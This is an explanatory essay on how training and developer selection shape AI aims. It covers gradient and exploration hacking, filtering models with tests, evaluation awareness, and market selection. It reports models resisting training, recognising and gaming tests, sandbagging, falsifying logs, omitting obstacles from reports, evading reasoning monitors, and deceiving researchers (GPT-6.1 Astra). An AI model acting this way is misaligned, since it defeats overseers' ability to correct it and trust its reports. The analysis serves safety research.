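The weakness of the argument is that gradient descent can remove the check as well as change the aim. Let $g$ be 0 for the model's old aim and 1 for the aim that training favours, and let $c$ be the strength of the check. A simple loss is

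$$L=(g-1)^2+10\,c\,g^2.$$

At $g=0$ the check's term is flat, so it doesn't affect the first update, and the aim starts to move. The check then begins to raise the loss, so gradient descent weakens it. If $c$ starts at 1 and can't fall below zero, the aim takes about five times as long to move 90% of the way as it would without the check.

A sharper check works better. A penalty of $10\,c\,|g|$ slopes steeply on both sides of zero and would hold the aim in place if training took infinitely small steps. With finite steps, the aim keeps overshooting zero slightly. Each overshoot adds a penalty that a weaker check would reduce, so gradient descent gradually weakens the check. Smaller steps slow this down, so such a check might outlast a training run.

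Hubinger no longer endorses the original example. A researcher who tried and failed to build toy versions by hand makes a more general case against gradient hacking. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, including those that implement the hack and those that connect it to the rest of the network. It keeps no record of earlier performance, so a model can't do worse now in exchange for doing better later. It also uses only the slope at the current point, so a model can't prevent an update by arranging to fail badly if its weights move a little further. If that failure happens, later updates reduce the damage.

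The researcher concludes that a hostile part of a network probably could not form or last for long under ideal gradient descent on fixed, randomly sampled data. Evolutionary search would be easier to exploit because it accepts helpful changes without finding the most helpful adjustment to every part. Real training also differs from the ideal. For instance, developers limit the size of large updates, and progress can be very slow where the loss is nearly flat. Either might let a hostile part persist for some time, but developers can usually monitor such conditions.

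Failed attempts to build a gradient hacker are only weak evidence that none can exist, as the researcher admits. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises a long group discussion about how to build one, which produced neither a good example nor a proof that one can't be built.

In *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples*, Richard Ngo also doubts that a model can create new local optima, which he expects to be rare in networks with many weights. But a model might not need one, because it might be able to influence which way training goes at a point where small differences lead it in very different directions. If the decision to do this came from general reasoning that the model uses for many other things, gradient descent might be slow to remove it. The effect would only have to last until people started using the model.

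### What changes in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model's actions help determine its training data, whereas most of the case against gradient hacking assumes that the model can't affect that data. Training can't reinforce an action that the model never tries, so a model that avoids a highly rewarded action can prevent the change that the reward would cause, without creating a ridge in the loss.

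Ngo now calls this *exploration hacking* and reserves "gradient hacking" for attempts to influence gradient descent itself. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to resist reinforcement learning could do so in some tasks, and that current frontier models sometimes reason about limiting their exploration when they know enough about their training. The fine-tuned models are evidence that resistance can work, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

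A model's output can also become training data for later models, for example when developers collect text from the internet. An odd habit could spread this way without any intent to pass it on, much as cheating spread between agents that read each other's work.

Ngo worries that gradient hacking may be too broad a category to be useful. An obedient model might know that taking over a data centre would earn high reward and still never try it. Ngo's original definition counts this as gradient hacking, because the model knows of a direction training could take and its choices keep training from going that way. Avoiding a rewarded action can therefore protect a good aim from a flawed reward, as well as protect a bad aim from correction.

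## Choosing among finished models with tests

Once training ends, the developer has to decide whether to release the model. Companies usually test it first, and if it does badly, they change something and train another one. At this stage the developer is literally selecting among whole trained models, keeping some and discarding others. A test used this way doesn't change a model's weights, so failing it doesn't train the model to pass. The same test can therefore be far more useful for choosing a model than for training one.

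### One test, two uses

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Of every 100 models trained with ideas picked at random, 9 of the 10 aligned ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards each failure and trains again until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Getting a pass takes between five and six training runs on average, since 18% of the models pass.

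The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. Suppose every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Gradient descent can then avoid the penalty by changing the weights slightly, without changing the model's aim. Nearly every model would pass, and the aligned share would probably stay near 10%. The 50% is a mathematical result, but this figure depends on the path that training takes.

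A donor who wants to give money to a French speaker faces the same problem. If the donor stops people in the street and asks each one to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. But people who speak no French will look up the answer if the donor puts the sentence on a poster beforehand.

If a second test is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, 8.1 aligned models and 0.9 misaligned ones out of every 100 pass both. The chance that a passing model is aligned rises to 90%, and getting one that passes takes about 11 training runs. But the method needs ideas that work reasonably often and a test that is reasonably good at telling aligned models from misaligned ones. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes one test has a 2% chance of being aligned.

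All these figures come from the filter formula, written here as odds. If $A$ means that a model is aligned and $T$ that it passes, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\text{not }A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid\text{not }A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not }A)}.$$

In the main example, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the test multiplies them by 9.

### When training on the test is better

One reply to this example points out that training on a test usually makes it worse at telling models apart, but may also produce more aligned models. Suppose that after such training every model passes, so the test no longer helps, but 60% of the models are aligned instead of 10%. The developer then has a 60% chance of getting an aligned model, compared with 50% from discarding models that fail, and needs only one training run. At \$10 billion a run, that would cost \$10 billion instead of about \$56 billion.

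Whether training on a test could help this much depends partly on when the developer does it. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake good behaviour, so the easiest way to pass may be to become better behaved. If early aims tend to last, the improvement could persist even after the model becomes able to cheat. The same training might only teach a capable model with settled aims what to hide. Nobody has measured how often either happens in large models.

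Some tests lower the share of aligned models among those a developer chooses, whether or not the developer also trains on them. For example, a developer that prefers models that admit few mistakes will choose a dishonest model that reports none over a mostly aligned model that makes some mistakes and reports them.

Real development falls between the two uses. Developers look at earlier models' scores when deciding what to try next, so their choices can gradually fit the test, as with any reused test set. This influence is much weaker than a gradient, but it can build up over a long series of models.

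### Training ideas that fail together

The 50% figure also assumes that each new model has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. But the same people propose most of the ideas and apply them to similar networks. Depending on how hard alignment is, many of these ideas might work or none might.

Suppose there is an equal chance that 20% of the ideas work and that none do. The average is still 10%, and a first model that passes still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a developer who keeps training until a model passes will eventually get one even if no idea works. Over both possibilities, that model has only a 35% chance of being aligned. If it comes after ten failures, the chance is 19%, because ten failures are evidence that none of the ideas work. A developer can also learn from failed models which ideas to drop, and so shouldn't simply pick again from the same list.

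### Misaligned models that always pass

Now suppose 5 of the 90 misaligned models in every 100 aim to be released. They recognise every test and show the behaviour the developer is looking for, so they always pass. The other 85 still pass each test 10% of the time, and the aligned models still pass each test 90% of the time. The developer keeps only models that pass every test.

| Tests | Aligned models left | Other misaligned models left | Release-seekers left | Aligned share | Release-seekers' share |
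|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 85 | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 5 | 40% | 22% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.85 | 5 | 58% | 36% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 0.09 | 5 | 59% | 40% |
| 10 | 3.5 | almost none | 5 | 41% | 59% |

The first two tests greatly raise the share of aligned models by removing nearly all the ordinary misaligned ones. After the third, further tests mainly remove aligned models that fail by accident, so the aligned share falls.

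A less strict rule avoids some of this loss. If the developer accepts any model that passes at least eight of the ten tests, about 93% of the aligned models pass and almost none of the ordinary misaligned ones do. Release-seekers then make up 35% of the accepted models. Even if the tests passed every aligned model and failed every ordinary misaligned one, 10 aligned models and 5 release-seekers would remain, so the release-seekers' share can't fall below a third unless some test detects them.

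This deliberately simple calculation assumes that the tests' errors are independent, that release-seekers never fail a test, and that five in every 100 models are release-seekers, which is an invented figure. If release-seekers failed each test 5% of the time, they would still pass more often than aligned models, and would still make up 46% of the models left after ten tests.

Adding a different kind of test can raise the aligned share much more than adding more tests of the same kind. Suppose that after two ordinary tests, the developer adds one that catches half of the release-seekers and is otherwise just as accurate. The aligned share rises from 58% to 74%, whereas a third ordinary test would raise it only to 59%. Four tests of the new kind would raise it to 94% if their mistakes were independent.

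One possible test is to inspect a model's internal computations. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that a model controls its actions much better than it controls how its thoughts look at a low level, so it may be unable to disguise them on purpose. But even when the model isn't trying to disguise anything, measurements of internal activity can be unreliable, and optimising against one could produce a change that makes it inaccurate.

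Developers also need to know how accurate their tests are. They can build models with known faults, such as flattering users or misbehaving only after a certain date, and count how many a test catches. If 10% of models are aligned, as in the original example, and a test catches 60% of the misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 20% chance of being aligned. If the test catches 99%, the chance is 91%. This method could overrate a test, because a planted fault may be easier to find than one that a capable model is trying to hide.

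### A second selection pressure

*The behavioral selection model* calls this cycle of testing and retraining *developer iteration*, and suggests that it can select against models that the training reward favours. For example, crude reward-seekers do well in training, but developers can expose them with a test that offers a reward for bad behaviour.

Suppose training raises the odds of getting a reward-seeker, rather than a model with the intended aim, by a factor of five. If 10% of reward-seekers and 90% of intended models then pass an inspection, the odds fall by a factor of nine, to five-ninths of their original value. A model that aims to be released may also gain a factor of five in training, but it passes every inspection, so its odds end up about 5.6 times as high as at the start.

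Influence-seekers and schemers both have reason to seek release, but either might fail the developer's tests. A model might know too little about its situation, plan badly, or reveal its aims in its written reasoning. Developer iteration therefore favours intended aims over crude reward-seeking, but it also favours the more competent models among those that want release.

Developers can also weaken a test by trying to fix the problems it reveals. If they keep seeing bad behaviour in an evaluation and train the model on similar situations, the model may develop a separate drive to behave well in evaluations. According to the essay, something like this seems to have happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

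### Selecting for models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Selection can unintentionally make it more common. In the example with release-seekers, about 6% of misaligned models recognise tests at the start. That share rises to 37% among misaligned models that pass one test and 85% among those that pass two. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved in the same way, and stopped copying when they received the test's inputs.

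Training can produce evaluation awareness before any developer chooses between finished models. OpenAI measured it over part of o3's reinforcement learning for capabilities, which included no alignment tests. The model wrote that it was being tested for alignment in 2% of its responses to alignment tests at the start of this period and 20.6% at the end. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. In one test, the model's reasoning about oversight increased while the length of its reasoning hardly changed, so the increase wasn't simply a result of the model writing more.

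OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the story of a task. Such reasoning may help a model earn reward on many tasks, which would explain why training strengthens it. In one test, researchers told the model that a high score would prevent its deployment, and it mentioned being evaluated more often as training went on. This increase didn't appear when they told it that a low score would prevent deployment.

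Metagaming doesn't always lead to good behaviour. In several alignment tests the model reasoned a lot about oversight and still misbehaved at a high rate. It could also misjudge what a test rewarded, for example by concluding that it should follow a dangerous instruction.

The changes between a late stage of this training and the released version of o3 show why a better test score can be hard to interpret. The table gives the share of responses with metagaming and the share with misaligned actions in two tests.

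| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming at release | Misaligned before | Misaligned at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to hide values above a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Doing deliberately badly on questions to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On the log test, further training may have taught the model to act honestly for good reasons, or to stop writing about oversight while still taking it into account. OpenAI was still working on ways to tell which had happened. On the other test, both metagaming and misbehaviour increased.

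OpenAI also describes how selection could continue after release. When developers catch a model misbehaving in use, they can turn the case into a new evaluation and use it to improve later models. This could remove the misbehaviour that developers see and leave misbehaviour that occurs only where nobody is watching. OpenAI found metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of its internal coding conversations. None of the confirmed cases in that sample, or in a sample from ChatGPT, showed awareness of being in real use.

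Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal recognition of tests grew during training, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. When researchers suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal activity as it ran, the model misbehaved more in some cases but remained at least as aligned as earlier Claude models. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain only part of the model's improvement on alignment tests.

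The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* attributes Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested mostly to alignment training, and o3's more to capabilities training. General ability may matter too, since across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones distinguished tests from ordinary use more clearly in their internal activity. A rise in awareness from one model to the next is therefore weak evidence that selection by developers caused the rise.

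More realistic tests help to some extent. Anthropic rewrote the scenarios in Petri, its tool for having one model test another, and added a classifier that checks how realistic they are. Across ten models, both changes reduced how often the tested model recognised an evaluation. But when another researcher removed the cues that Sonnet 4.5 had been using to detect tests, the model began to notice different ones. After each improvement, the misaligned models left for the developer to choose from are also those that can still tell a test from real use.

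### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

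This was a real rejection of a finished candidate, and a costly one for a company in close competition with others. It applied to one model and not to the whole 6.1 series, since OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers a sibling called GPT-6.1 Terra. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.)

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) compares it with the previously released GPT-6 Astra, in highlights that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, but the new one was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of evaluation awareness. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

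Similar scores are less reassuring if the newer model recognises more of the tests. Suppose, as an extreme case, that two models always behave well when they recognise a test, and that each misbehaves in 5% of all tests. If the older model recognises 20% of tests, it misbehaves in 6.25% of the rest. If the newer one recognises 60%, it misbehaves in 12.5% of the rest, twice as often. These numbers are invented, and the o3 results show that models can recognise oversight and misbehave anyway, so the real difference could be much smaller. Mowshowitz similarly argues that evaluations become more misleading over time, so an unchanged score indicates a decline.

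A good result is also stronger evidence if developers never used the test to design or train the model. If developers reject a model and use its failures to guide the training of the next, a pass on the same tests is weaker evidence, although the guidance may also have made the new model better. In September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training. This is useful because a test built after training can't have shaped the model directly, though similar tests might have.

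The revised card also warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row. A clean record over 300 tests therefore doesn't confidently rule out a 1% failure rate, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million tasks. This calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

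### Selection by the market

Customers choose among the models that developers release, and other companies copy the successful ones. Some researchers argue that this amounts to natural selection and will favour AI systems that act against human interests. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it may often do better for its owner. Companies and armies that refuse to use such agents could lose to rivals that do. This selection doesn't require the agents to have selfish intent. It can also move much faster than natural selection in animals, because new generations of software can arrive far more quickly.

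The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits change under selection, shows what the argument requires. Let $z_i$ be how often design $i$ breaks rules and $w_i$ its success, measured so that the average is 1. The average rate of rule-breaking then changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,z_i)+E[w_i\,\Delta z_i].$$

The covariance is positive if designs that break more rules are more successful. The other term is the average change between each design and its successors.

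Suppose two designs start with equal shares of the market, and one breaks rules in 30% of tasks and the other in 10%. If customers prefer the design that breaks rules more often by 60 to 40, the average rises from 20% to 22%. But if developers also retrain the successors of both designs to break rules half as often, the average falls to 11%. Wild animals have no developer to retrain them, so the argument for natural selection applies to models only if developers are unable or unwilling to correct what the market favours. Competition could make them unwilling.

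Customers may not favour bad behaviour. Most of the user feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, is negative. Mowshowitz complains that the model is good at pursuing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would prioritise making its next models nicer to work with.

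That pressure works only on faults that customers notice and mind. A customer may never discover that an agent left a problem out of its report, and may not care if the agent saves money by harming somebody else. Agents that cause such harm would be less successful if laws made their owners or developers pay for it, or if competitors agreed not to use them.
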